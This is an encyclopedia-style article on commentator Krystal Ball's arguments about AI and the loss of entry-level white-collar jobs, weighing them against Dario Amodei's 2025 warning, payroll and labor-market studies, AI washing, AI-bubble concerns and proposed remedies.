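# Krystal Ball on AI, job loss and white-collar work

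## Krystal Ball, Breaking Points and the warnings about office jobs

Krystal Ball is an American political commentator who co-hosts Breaking Points, a political news show on YouTube and podcast platforms. She is a left populist who sees politics as a conflict between ordinary workers and a wealthy elite, and she wants to shift income and power to the workers. On the show she argues that AI threatens entry-level white-collar jobs, such as junior analyst, research assistant and junior programmer, and that owners will collect the gains while workers bear the losses. She criticizes the AI industry, but some of its leaders also warn that AI threatens these jobs. The best-known warning about office jobs came in May 2025 from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

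### Career and politics

Ball has an economics degree from the University of Virginia and is a certified public accountant. She ran for Congress in Virginia as a Democrat in 2010, lost, and moved into television. From 2012 to 2015 she co-hosted The Cycle on MSNBC, a liberal cable news channel, and came away with a low opinion of how such channels choose stories. In Current Affairs' *Krystal Ball on How To Fix American Politics and Media*, an interview from just after the 2024 election, she recalled asking to cover the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a proposed trade deal, and being told by producers that people didn't really care about it. By her account, the producers hadn't checked but assumed the country wasn't interested because they and their friends weren't, and bad trade deals then became a central issue of the 2016 election.

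Her economic complaint is older than the current wave of AI. In a 2014 commentary urging Hillary Clinton not to run for president, she said that corporate profits were soaring while working people got almost nothing from the recovery, and that the United States had "two economies". Economists measure something similar with the labor share, the part of national income that employees receive as wages and benefits. As a remedy, she proposed in her 2017 book, *Reversing the Apocalypse*, that the Democratic Party return to the politics of the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's program of public works and economic intervention in the 1930s. She supported Bernie Sanders for president in 2020.

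Ball's Current Affairs interview helps make sense of her later comments on AI. She thought that economic insecurity had "really moved up the income ladder" and that class solidarity with college-educated people was possible because many of them now felt it too. That gives a left populist a reason to care about junior analysts as well as factory workers. She also said that she tries never to treat voters with contempt, but that commentators should be blunt about the actions and motives of people with power, a group that would include the heads of AI companies.

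Ball joined Rising, a web show run by the Washington newspaper The Hill, in 2018. Saagar Enjeti, a commentator from the populist right, became her co-host the next year. They left in 2021 to start their own show, Breaking Points, which launched that June.

### How the show works

The show usually pairs a host from the left with one from the populist right. Ball and Enjeti present on Mondays, Tuesdays and Thursdays, and Ryan Grim (left) and Emily Jashinsky (right) present on Wednesdays. On Fridays a looser group talks from home, and the producer Griffin Davis moderates. About two million people subscribe to the YouTube channel. In March 2026 the show ranked 16th among podcasts on YouTube in the United States and 72nd on Spotify.

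Most of the show's money comes from paying subscribers, with some from advertisements that YouTube and the podcast network insert. The hosts don't read ads or talk to corporate advertisers. Ball told Current Affairs that they made this a rule so that nobody could even ask whether a bank or a drug company had shaped their coverage. The rule helps her commentary on AI, since technology companies advertise heavily and she doesn't have to keep them happy. But subscribers can still leave, and Ball herself named the danger of creators telling an audience what it wants to hear. The show's makers describe Breaking Points as "anti-establishment" on Apple's podcast directory, and people who pay for that are presumably open to criticism of tech billionaires. Ball responds that the audience is mixed and that plenty of viewers agree with Enjeti more than with her.

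Ball, from the left, and Enjeti, from the right, agree more about AI than about most subjects. In their segments on it, both mostly distrust the companies, doubt the investment figures, and worry about what happens to young workers. Enjeti often adds to Ball's claims about AI rather than challenging them.

Ball's remarks on AI come mostly in off-the-cuff conversation about the week's news. In the 27 February episode of Breaking Points, *Zohran Flawless Trump Victory, 1st AI Mass Layoff, Anthropic DEFIES Hegseth* (2026), Davis asked her about the payments company Block, which had just cut 40% of its staff. Its head, Jack Dorsey, had attributed the decision to AI. During a long answer, Ball told viewers that she was no analyst and knew nothing about the company beyond what she had read on Twitter the day before. She passed on the suspicion that Dorsey had simply hired too many people during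 the pandemic, which would make this a case of AI washing (blaming AI for layoffs made for other reasons). She added that Dorsey denied it, but called the question "kind of irrelevant" because investors had rewarded the cut either way.

Ball typically says what she doesn't know, reports objections, and moves quickly to the political point. It would be a mistake to hold each sentence to the standard of a written article or to treat a remark about one day's headline as a settled position. Her view of the technology changed a good deal between November 2025 and February 2026, so any quotation from her should be dated.

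Each quote also has to be matched to its speaker. The transcripts of these shows are machine-generated and have no speaker labels. Sometimes a co-host addresses Ball by name just before she answers, as in the Block discussion. Elsewhere the only clue is that the speaker refers to "Saagar" in the third person, which rules out Enjeti. The hosts agree so much about AI that the content of a line seldom shows who said it.

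### Amodei's warning of May 2025

Amodei gave his warning in late May 2025, in an interview for the Axios column *Behind the Curtain*. According to the column, he said that within one to five years AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20%. He named technology, finance, law and consulting among the fields at risk. He also said AI companies and the government should stop "sugar-coating" what was coming.

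People often repeat this loosely. Amodei said "could", and the half refers only to entry-level office jobs, which are a part of office jobs and a smaller part of all jobs. The unemployment figure is a separate claim about the whole workforce. It is in some ways bolder, because the American rate was a little over 4% at the time and even his low end would more than double it. Both numbers are the judgment of someone who sees the technology early and up close and also sells it, and he did not explain in the interview how he had arrived at them.

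The column then describes how the losses would happen, drawing on Amodei and others. First the models keep improving until they match people at more and more tasks. Meanwhile the government says little, for fear of alarming workers or falling behind China, and most workers take no notice. Then employers see the savings, almost all at once. They stop opening new positions, stop replacing people who leave, and only after that begin to replace existing staff with AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves instead of only answering questions. On this account, job applicants lose out first, and layoff announcements don't include the jobs that companies never advertise.

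Amodei conceded that customers were not yet using AI mainly for automation (doing the job). Anthropic's own research at the time found more augmentation (helping a person do a job). He expected automation to become the more common use within "as little as a couple of years or less".

Axios offered thin evidence that a shift was already under way. The column listed 6,000 layoffs at Microsoft, 1,500 at Walmart's corporate offices and 500 at the security company CrowdStrike, but it included a company statement mentioning AI only for CrowdStrike. Perhaps more telling, Axios disclosed that its own managers had to explain why AI would not be doing a job before they could get approval to fill it. This is a firsthand example, from one employer, of how AI could reduce hiring.

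What did Amodei want done? His first request was simply candor: "The first step is warn." AI companies and the government should tell people plainly which jobs were vulnerable, so that workers could think again about their careers. Anthropic had started publishing data on how people in different occupations used Claude, and he hoped other companies would do the same. The column's further suggestions, which its writers distilled from talks with Anthropic and with others, were more conventional:

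- teach workers to use AI as an aid in their current jobs, which might slow the losses
- get chief executives to educate themselves and their staff
- brief members of Congress properly, perhaps through a joint committee on AI
- start debating policy for the aftermath, from retraining to ways of sharing out the wealth of the AI companies

Amodei was fairly specific about the last of these. He said it would involve "taxes on people like me", and maybe on AI companies in particular. He suggested a "token tax", under which the government would take perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model and redistribute it. According to the column, this could raise trillions of dollars if AI advances as fast as he expects. But at 3%, raising one trillion dollars would require about 33 trillion dollars in AI revenue, roughly what the entire US economy produces in a year. To raise trillions, the tax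 would have to run for a long time or be set at a much higher rate.

He also made an argument that a left populist could have made. Democracy, he said, depends on ordinary people having leverage because they create economic value, and if AI took that leverage away, inequality would become "scary". But he did not propose stopping AI development. He compared AI to a train that nobody can halt by stepping in front of it, and thought the most anyone could do was steer it ten degrees. He believed China would not slow down even if the United States did.

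Amodei may have been advertising, since an AI that can replace half of all junior office workers is a very valuable product. Axios noted that he had spent the same day on stage promoting what his models could do. He knew the objection and asked skeptics to consider what would follow if the companies turned out to be right, and a seller's forecast can indeed be both self-serving and correct. Others also took the threat seriously. Morris (2025), in *Anthropic CEO warns AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs*, noted that the venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee had called predictions of 50% job displacement by 2027 "uncannily accurate". Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, told Axios that AI would "eviscerate" the office jobs people hold in their twenties and that the issue would matter in the 2028 election. Like the audience of Breaking Points, the people who shared this worry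 came from the populist right as well as the left.

Amodei's own emphasis changed. By May 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) was describing him as "changing the narrative".

### Ball's segments on AI, by date

The available record includes no response by Ball to Amodei's warning in May or June 2025 and no segment of hers on AI from 2023 or 2024. The dated record of her comments begins in November 2025. Nearly all of the commentary that can be tied to her comes from two episodes, one from that month and one from February 2026.

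- Autumn 2025, apparently. Citarella, in *Krystal Ball*, introduces a long interview with her on his podcast Doomscroll under the label "Unabashed Left Populism". The page is undated, but it refers to Zohran Mamdani's win in New York and to the podcast's fall season. It lists "the looming threat of AI" among the topics of a bonus episode, without saying what she thought about it.

- 13 November 2025. Breaking Points' *WH REFUSES To Publish Job Loss Data* starts from the missing official jobs report for October and turns to AI, including her account of why companies are hiring fewer beginners. The date follows from the show's reference to a statement "yesterday" by the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt. Paoli (2025), in *White House official says October jobs and inflation data are likely to*, puts that statement on Wednesday the 12th.

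- 27 February 2026. This is the Breaking Points episode on the layoffs at Block. It also covers Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. One speaker, who from the context is almost certainly Ball, says she is persuaded that AGI already exists. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

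- 1 May 2026. Breaking Points' *New Iran Strikes Imminent?, Platner Beats Mills, AI UnderClass, JPMorgan MeToo* (2026) has the Friday team discussing a New York Times piece about fears of an AI underclass. The episode description doesn't say whether Ball took part.

- 14 May 2026. Ball and Enjeti host Breaking Points' *JD Gaslights On Trump Not Caring About US Finances* (2026), with Zach Exley, a former adviser to Sanders, as guest. Exley argues that AI will take over all knowledge work and leave capitalism without customers. The theory is his, and hosting him doesn't make it hers. Earlier in the episode one of the hosts, probably Ball, remarks that unemployment is still relatively low and that the latest report showed more than 100,000 new jobs. Amodei's window of one to five years was then about to open.

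- 8 June 2026. Breaking Points' *Chips Stocks Hammered, Trump Floats Gov Stake In AI Companies* (2026) deals with a fall in technology shares and with the idea of an AI bubble, the view that investment in AI far exceeds what its revenue can repay, so that a crash will follow. The guest, Jeff Stein, reports on a proposal by President Trump for the government to take ownership stakes in companies such as OpenAI. The episode summary refers only to "hosts", so nothing in it can safely count as Ball's.

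## How she says AI removes the first jobs of a career

In Ball's account, AI can lead to job loss even if it isn't good at the job. In the November 2025 segment on Breaking Points, she said that companies assume they will be able to replace entry-level workers with AI, although they haven't yet figured out how, and so are already "hiring fewer people based on their assumption". The words are almost certainly hers, because the same speaker had referred to Enjeti by name a few minutes earlier and later returned to the point with "like I was saying before".

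When she returned to the subject, Ball added that tariffs and Trump had made the economy feel "a little wobbly", so employers were reluctant to hire even apart from AI. Junior staff compile spreadsheets and crunch numbers for the people above them, and she wondered how a workforce functions if new graduates never get that experience.

### Hiring on a forecast

An employer who lays somebody off needs something to take over the work at once, while one who leaves a vacancy open only needs colleagues to cope for a while. Leaving it open is therefore a low-risk way to wait for software that doesn't work yet. So jobs can disappear even if AI disappoints, which is how Ball could doubt the chatbots and still expect job losses from them. But these jobs ought to come back, since a company that has guessed wrong will eventually run short of people. The lasting harm would fall on those who graduated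 in the meantime, because employers could then choose a new graduate over someone who has spent three years working in a café.

Many executives say their organizations act on forecasts about AI. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential*, reported on a survey of 1,006 executives around the world. According to Cheapism's summary, only 2% of organizations had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use, while far more had cut staff or slowed hiring because of what they expected AI to do later.

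Marco Amitrano, chief of the British arm of the accounting and consulting firm PwC, for example, was cutting entry-level jobs while taking a "watch and wait" approach to AI, as Fore (2025) reported in *PwC's U.K. chief admits he's cutting back entry-level jobs*. The firm was taking on 200 fewer graduates. Amitrano mainly blamed a slowdown in investment and deal-making but also mentioned AI, according to Mousicos (2025) in *PwC Set To Cut 200 Entry-Level Jobs As Chief Looks To AI*. Ball names both factors too, but he gave the economy more weight than she did.

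Other executives expect AI to increase hiring. Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) covers a poll of large American companies by the consultancy KPMG, in which 9% of chief executives planned to cut staff that year because of AI and 55% expected to hire more. The two surveys don't directly contradict each other, since a company can hire AI specialists and still take fewer graduates, but they show how much the results depend on the question asked.

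### The consultant who automated his own job

Ball illustrated the argument with a magazine story about a young man who goes to a good college, gets a job at a consulting firm, helps clients automate their work so that they need fewer people, and in the end "automates himself out of existence". It reminded her of a 2012 ad against Mitt Romney by a pro-Obama group, in which a worker recalled helping to build the stage from which he and his colleagues were then told they were losing their jobs. The transcript credits the article to the New Yorker, but that may well be a mistake for New York magazine.

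The consultant is very probably Donald King, whom Burleigh (2025) profiled a week later in *This 26-year-old was laid off from his 'dream job' at PwC*. King joined PwC in New York after graduating in 2021, talked his way onto its AI team, and worked 60 to 80 hours a week building AI agents for large companies. PwC laid him off in October 2024, two hours after he presented his winning project from a company hackathon, a set of agents that automated manual tasks.

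Unlike Ball, King doesn't believe that AI automated his job. He thinks he was a more or less random casualty of a firm that had hired too many people in earlier years, so the most memorable part of Ball's story is probably wrong. He does believe that his agents contributed to layoffs at the client companies ("It's 100% connected"), but he infers this from cuts he saw there the following year. The story also doesn't fit Ball's argument very well, because she was talking about people who never get a first job, and King lost a job he already had, three years into his career. The 200 graduates PwC didn't hire would have been a better example.

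### Payroll records of young workers

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in total from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far a language model could take over their tasks, and compared headcounts with those of November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

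Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left employment in the exposed groups 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The same calculation with data up to July 2025 gave 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, which counts against the idea that the exposed occupations were just doing badly overall.

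The economists then asked whether employers were losing more young workers or hiring fewer. Young workers were leaving or losing their jobs less often than before, and this drop was no smaller where exposure to AI was high, so the gap between more and less exposed occupations came from hiring. The payroll records support this part of Ball's account best.

They offer less support for her view that companies are acting on an assumption alone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people do with Claude, and found the declines in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to it. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly work alongside the AI. If managers were acting only on expectations about future AI, there would be less reason for hiring to track how people already use Claude. By mid-2026 AI was probably doing some of the junior work, although managers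 may also be acting on expectations in the occupations where they see it working.

None of this proves that AI caused the decline, and the economists don't claim it does. The gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is about 18 percentage points, but it shrinks to about 9 once the economists adjust for how many people in each occupation went to college. Something else may be hurting graduates, or AI may affect graduate work in particular, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect they are trying to measure. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and some of the divergence between occupations began before ChatGPT.

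Fortune (2026) describes a Harvard working paper based on 62 million workers, which also found that junior hiring fell, by nearly 8% within six quarters, at companies that adopted AI. Those companies froze new positions rather than laying people off.

### Why total unemployment can stay low

Studies of the whole workforce find very little effect of AI on jobs. Six weeks before Ball's segment, Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) reported that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the change had begun before AI was widely used. Its measures of exposure to AI showed no relation to employment or unemployment. Kelly (2026) reports in *One chart shows AI's jobs impact* that an update the following June found much the same, and that the Yale researchers compared AI's impact to that of the early internet.

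Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, agreed in a July 2026 essay, which Lichtenberg (2026) summarizes in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*. Unemployment was 4.2% in June and had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often give to Claude than among others. McCrory didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably in the next year either. He pointed out that there was no occupation in which Claude handled every task, and that people with more expertise got better results from it. But he conceded that hiring of young workers had softened in jobs highly exposed to AI.

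He can hold both views because the group is small. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the ADP sample in November 2022, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. Those in the exposed groups were roughly 4% of all workers, so a shortfall of a fifth among them comes to less than 1% of total employment, in a sample that grew by 6% over the period. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), from the Dallas Federal Reserve, found a link between exposure and falling employment only for younger workers, and so only a slight effect on national unemployment.

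The unemployment rate also leaves out much of what Ball describes. Statisticians assign jobless people to occupations by their last job, so a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but has only worked in a café counts as an unemployed café worker if she is out of work. More likely, she still works at the café and counts as employed.

In April 2026, Noam Scheiber, a New York Times reporter who had written a book about college-educated workers, described such a case to Ball and Enjeti in Breaking Points' *Professor Marandi On Iran Talks, Allbirds Rebrand As AI, College Grads Screwed* (2026). Kaya Barrett studied communications at Towson University in Maryland and applied for dozens of jobs in her last year, but ended up staying at the Apple Store where she had worked as a student, an outcome counted as a success in the official figures.

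People like Barrett were common long before ChatGPT, which is a problem for Ball's argument. Near the end of the interview, one of the hosts, most likely Ball, asked how AI was affecting graduates' prospects. Scheiber replied that most of what he had written about "happens pre-AI". He expected AI to push the anger further up the income scale, but said that so far it had hit few workers other than programmers. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* also counts against her argument, even though the institute is a left-leaning think tank that might have been expected to take her side. The institute found that the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't require a degree had risen only slightly in three years and was still lower than in 2017. It did not think exposure to AI was driving the weakness in their job market.

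### Other causes, and AI washing

Unemployment among new graduates was 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief published that year by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. One of its authors is Erika McEntarfer, the former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics whose firing came up in the November segment. The brief says AI may be part of the reason but finds the timing odd, because hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall in 2022, when AI could do very little.

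Ball's mechanism partly answers this, because managers who act on expectations don't have to wait for the technology. But it can't explain a fall that began before ChatGPT, when few managers expected AI to replace entry-level workers. Two studies that SIEPR cites place the start between March 2022, when the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates, and that November, when ChatGPT came out. Remote work may have mattered too, since newcomers learn more slowly when nobody is sitting next to them. When the Stanford economists allowed for such factors, the decline among entry-level workers became notable only in 2024. AI is a more plausible cause from then on, because it was much better by then and many more companies were using it.

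AI washing makes the causes harder to separate. NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, reports a survey in which 59% of 1,000 hiring managers admitted that they emphasize AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than money trouble. The Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* quotes the view that it is politically easier to attribute reduced hiring of young people to AI than to Trump's trade policy. Employers attributed about 55,000 layoffs in 2025 to AI, according to figures from the research firm Challenger cited by Fortune (2026). That count could greatly overstate AI's effect, but it could also understate the number of jobs lost because it leaves out hiring freezes.

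Surveys of employers have the same weakness, because the managers who answer them also choose the public explanation. Payroll records avoid this problem, but they don't include employers' reasons. Ball's account also has two causes in it. A manager who leaves a post empty because sales look uncertain and AI looks promising can truthfully name either one, and may not know which was decisive.

### The training ladder

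Enjeti, who appears to have spoken after Ball in the November segment, gave a different reason for caring about junior work. He said that newcomers learn how to write an email and behave like an adult, watch others do harder things, and slowly get some responsibility, and that the purpose of the work is hardly to teach skills.

The Stanford findings support this concern. Young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge people can write down and teach in class, while experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and mentoring. If experience protects people from AI, junior jobs are where they get that experience.

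Employers should worry about this too. The MIT researcher Andrew McAfee warns in Fortune (2026) that companies cutting entry-level hiring are probably giving up "the skilled people of the future". Each company can sensibly make the cuts anyway and hope to recruit those people later from a competitor that trained them, but if every company does this, nobody will train them.

Some evidence suggests a less gloomy outcome. SIEPR describes an experiment at a call center where an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% overall and by 30% among novices, while the best agents gained nothing. A tool like that could make beginners worth hiring sooner. Employers may also be raising the requirements for entry-level jobs instead of eliminating the jobs. Fortune cites PwC data showing that traditional entry-level openings fell by 10% from 2019, while those demanding more advanced skills grew by 35%. But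 the more advanced openings don't help a 22-year-old who has had nowhere to learn those skills.

### Amodei's second thoughts and Chibber's objection

Amodei, whose 2025 warning framed the debate, has shifted between positions. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May, on stage with Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, he cited the Jevons paradox, named after a British economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased coal use. On this view, if AI does 90% of a job, people spend all their time on the remaining 10% and produce about ten times as much. The work gets cheaper, customers buy more of it, and employment doesn't fall. He added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might strain the system. By June he was saying that the technology might inherently cause lasting job loss, and he called for wage insurance and a universal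 basic income.

Even if the Jevons argument is right, it is about total demand. In Lichtenberg's example, growing demand for legal services helps a law firm's partners, but not its first-year associates if AI now reviews the documents. Amodei said that companies could choose between doing the same work with fewer people and doing more with the same number, and Ball's account amounts to a prediction that they will choose the first.

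Vivek Chibber, a Marxist sociologist, thinks the left is worrying about the wrong thing. In *Is AI Coming for Our Jobs?*, a February 2026 episode of his podcast, he called the effects on employment so far "very, very small" and mostly a continuation of what computers had done for 35 years. He accused journalists of projecting one trade's losses onto the whole economy. He argued that automation also lowers prices and raises incomes, which creates work elsewhere, and that in two centuries it has never permanently raised unemployment. His example was cash machines. Banks installed huge numbers of them, but teller jobs rose by perhaps 10–15% because more profitable banks opened more branches. Lichtenberg notes, however, that teller jobs later fell sharply.

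Chibber also thought, wrongly, that progress in AI was already leveling off. His historical argument doesn't depend on that, and it is a serious objection to predictions of mass unemployment. It is weaker against Ball's claim about first jobs, because an economy can replace every job it loses and still leave some graduates unable to start a career. Chibber accepts that individual workers bear the costs of such changes. He wants society to pay for them through generous unemployment insurance, retraining, and free medical care and child care, but he doubts that American unions are strong enough to win any of it.

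## Who she says pays for AI and who gains

Chibber doubted that American unions could win workers much protection, and Ball's account of who gains and loses from AI also starts from the weakness of unions. In the November 2025 segment on Breaking Points, she said the only thing better for employers than a low-wage, non-union workforce is no workforce at all. She called this "the ultimate capitalist dream" and said the AI companies were aiming for it.

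Some companies do sell AI in almost those terms. Bernie Sanders's staff collected examples in the Senate HELP Committee's *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025). The startup Artisan advertised with the slogan "stop hiring humans". Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, told investors that driverless trucking meant "no workers compensation". Mechanize, another startup, called its potential market "absurdly large", citing the total income that workers earn. These sales pitches don't prove that the products work, but the sellers presumably know what their customers and investors want to hear.

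Ball also thinks that the link between profits and jobs has broken. She said there used to be a good free-market case for giving corporations what they wanted, because they would grow and hire. The old saying that what's good for General Motors is good for America "wasn't totally true, but it had some truth". Now, she said, the best thing a company can do is lay off its workers, and the interests of corporations and of the average American are "directly at odds". She admitted that markets had always rewarded cost-cutting, but AI could change the hiring that used to follow. GM couldn't sell many more cars without hiring people to build them, whereas a company whose software does the work might grow without adding staff.

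"Directly at odds" is too strong if taken literally, since unemployment was still low in June 2026 after a long rise in share prices. Walmart is a better example for her because, according to Sanders's staff, it cut 70,000 jobs over five years while its annual revenue grew by $150 billion. In an odder example, an unexpectedly strong jobs report in June 2026 helped send the technology-heavy Nasdaq index down 4.2%. The hosts explained on Breaking Points that investors feared the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates, which would make it more expensive to borrow money for data centers. Good news about jobs could hurt share prices long before AI.

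### Power in a few hands

Ball thinks the owners would gain power as well as money. In the November segment she read out a warning from a leader of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that AI could eliminate most jobs in 10 to 20 years and that technology companies should act as guardians of humanity. She did not feel good about Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman, Elon Musk or Peter Thiel in that role. She added that she wouldn't want any one person to have that kind of power, even the best and most intelligent person she could think of.

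She thinks the danger is that the billionaires are working to make everyone else "absolutely irrelevant", whether or not they are bad people. Striking or quitting gives employees leverage only if the company needs them. Amodei had made much the same point about leverage in May 2025, but he was building the technology anyway.

### If AI doesn't pay

Ball argued that workers could lose even if AI fails in Breaking Points' *1929 Crash AGAIN?*, a segment from about mid-October 2025, judging by its references to OpenAI's new deal with the chipmaker Broadcom and a coming meeting between Trump and Zelensky. She said that if the technology disappoints, investors will eventually notice and the market will crash, and that if it delivers, there will be mass layoffs. Enjeti listed three outcomes and liked none of them: the companies succeed and create a surveillance state run by oligarchs, they fall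 short without a crash, or they fall short with one. Ball added a fourth, in which one company reaches AGI, its rivals' investors lose their money, and the country gets both layoffs and a crash. She thought wealth and power would almost certainly become more concentrated whatever happened.

The hosts used a JP Morgan figure to show how much AI would have to earn. In November Ball recalled it roughly, as $34 from every iPhone user, and Enjeti later read out the details. His number appears in the automatic transcript as "$34 and $72", but the correct figure is $34.72 a month, as in OODA Loop's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend*. *How is AI being monetized?* (Aliaga, 2026), by the bank's own strategist, rounds it to $35 and puts the revenue needed for a 10% return at $650 billion a year.

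Revenue of $650 billion a year is about $54.2 billion a month. That equals $34.72 a month from each of 1.56 billion people, roughly the number of iPhone users in the world, or $180 a month from each Netflix subscriber. The 10% is the yearly return on the money invested, not a profit margin on sales. If the companies could keep every dollar, $650 billion would be a 10% return on $6.5 trillion. But they also have to pay for electricity, staff and new chips, so the same revenue would give a 10% return only on a smaller investment.

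Enjeti compared these expectations with OpenAI's revenue, which he put at about $20 billion a year. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the whole industry would share the $650 billion. The iPhone figure only illustrates the scale, since much of the money would have to come from businesses. American employees receive roughly $16 trillion a year in pay and benefits, and $650 billion is about 4% of that. So AI could pay for itself while replacing far fewer than all workers, and some of the revenue that prevented a crash might be money that employers used to spend on wages. The revenue could also come from new products or from customers outside the United States, in which case American workers wouldn't necessarily lose anything.

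Enjeti said a crash could hurt people who had never bought an AI stock, because life insurers and pension funds have money in AI. He also pointed to 2008, when people who had never taken out a subprime loan lost their jobs while the bankers mostly stayed rich. Ball thought the danger "vastly worse" than in the dot-com crash of 2000, because more money was at stake and there was less real economic activity to fall back on. Debt adds to the risk, and J.P. Morgan's *Top Market Takeaways* (2026) mentions plans by the largest cloud companies to borrow $150 billion to $200 billion in 2026 alone.

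Jeff Stein, the guest in the June 2026 episode, cited a comparison between Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, and Microsoft in 1999. Microsoft's market value peaked that year at 6% of GDP and later fell to 3%, whereas Nvidia's had come close to 20%. Stein added that Microsoft went on to be extremely profitable, so a bubble in a company's shares doesn't mean that the company or its technology is worthless.

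The crash argument is in tension with Ball's claim that companies and workers are directly at odds. If a fall in the stock market would ruin ordinary people, they have some interest in companies doing well. Her two claims are consistent only if workers share in the losses much more than in the gains. That is plausible, because people lose their jobs in a recession whether or not they own shares, and wealthy households own most of the shares.

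By June 2026 she apparently no longer saw the bubble and the transformation as alternatives. In an episode that month, a speaker who was almost certainly Ball said that AI was "both a bubble" and going to be extraordinarily transformational. An automatic summary credits the line to Stein, but the speaker mentions talking to Zach Exley about it and then asks Enjeti whether he agrees. She reasoned that many startups used DeepSeek, which was nearly as good as the American models and far cheaper, so AI might become something like a utility, which changes the economy without making its suppliers rich.

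If she is right about that, the AI companies' shareholders could lose, while employers who get cheap AI, and perhaps their customers, would gain. Workers whom AI replaces would still be worse off, but her case that a handful of AI companies will hold all the power would be weaker. Enjeti was less sure, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic were taking in billions of dollars even though DeepSeek was available.

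The crash had still not come by early December 2026. In These Times' *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* made the same argument that month, that the industry was a disaster for workers "boom or bust". A day later Ball was Ali's guest in *How Does the Majority Protect Itself from the Technofascist Collapse?* In the introduction, Ali describes a "ponzi scheme economy" on the verge of busting.

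### Where Enjeti agrees

Enjeti set out his own position in *The Politics of AI Are About to Explode*, a November 2025 episode of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast. He thought opposition to AI was growing across the political spectrum, from the conservative commentator Matt Walsh to Enjeti's left-wing colleague Ryan Grim, because people felt they had no control over AI and didn't trust the few chief executives who did. He compared this with the 1880s and 1890s, when American farmers who had first welcomed the railroads revolted against the companies that ran them. He saw little chance of serious antitrust action while the Trump administration needed AI stocks to make the economy look strong.

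Like Ball, Enjeti thinks a few owners have too much power and expects the public to pay for a crash. But while Ball talks about employers and workers, he talks more about an economy that has replaced making things with financial tricks. In October he described how OpenAI would agree to buy a company's chips and receive some of its shares, which then rose on the news and in effect covered the cost of the chips. Ordinary, useful AI doesn't bother him, and he said he would be happy with "a better math machine". He also wondered whether the economy had become too fake to crash, though he admitted this was a way of coping.

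### Remedies

Ball is much more specific about the harm than about what should be done about it. She has supported Sanders and called for a return to New Deal politics, but neither commits her to a particular AI policy. Her interview on Citarella's podcast, Doomscroll, came out on 8 September 2025, according to a listing for the podcast. In the bonus episode, she and Citarella discussed what a left-wing version of tariffs would be, but his description doesn't connect this with AI.

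The fullest proposal on Breaking Points came from Exley in May 2026. He expects the AI companies to fail along with the rest of the economy when customers run out. He said the public should then buy their data centers cheaply instead of bailing out the owners. Exley expected Enjeti to object, but Enjeti replied that he didn't know why Exley thought he would. Ball called Exley's work "extremely important" and urged viewers to read his report, but she did not say she supported the plan. Her warmth is unsurprising, since Exley co-founded the campaign group Justice Democrats with Ball's husband, Kyle Kulinski.

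One of the hosts, probably Ball, also raised the bleaker possibility that the wealthy already do so much of the spending that companies might not need the rest of the population even as customers. Exley answered that the top 20% do account for more than half of consumption but would be the first to lose their jobs to AI. That is a good answer for well-paid professionals, but it applies less to people who live off what they own.

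She has been more sympathetic to blocking data centers. In October she complained that they raise electricity bills and can dry up wells, and said one was planned near her home, which relies on well water. In May she described local opposition as the one pressure point people have. Blocking a data center may help its neighbors, but it doesn't help graduates who can't find jobs.

Public ownership was also under discussion in Washington by June. OpenAI had offered to give the government some of its shares, and Fortune (2026) reports industry estimates of perhaps 1% to 5%. Ball, if she was the speaker, suspected that the company feared a crash and wanted to be sure of a bailout. Stein wasn't convinced, because a government that had paid nothing for its shares would have no investment to rescue. He thought OpenAI might be hoping for lighter regulation, since rules that cut its profits would then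 cut the public's income too.

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders proposed something much more drastic: a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, that would also give the government votes and board seats. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026) warns that the larger the public stake, the more the government would gain from letting AI companies do as they like, which would give it reason to remove regulations, suppress competition and tolerate the exploitation of workers.

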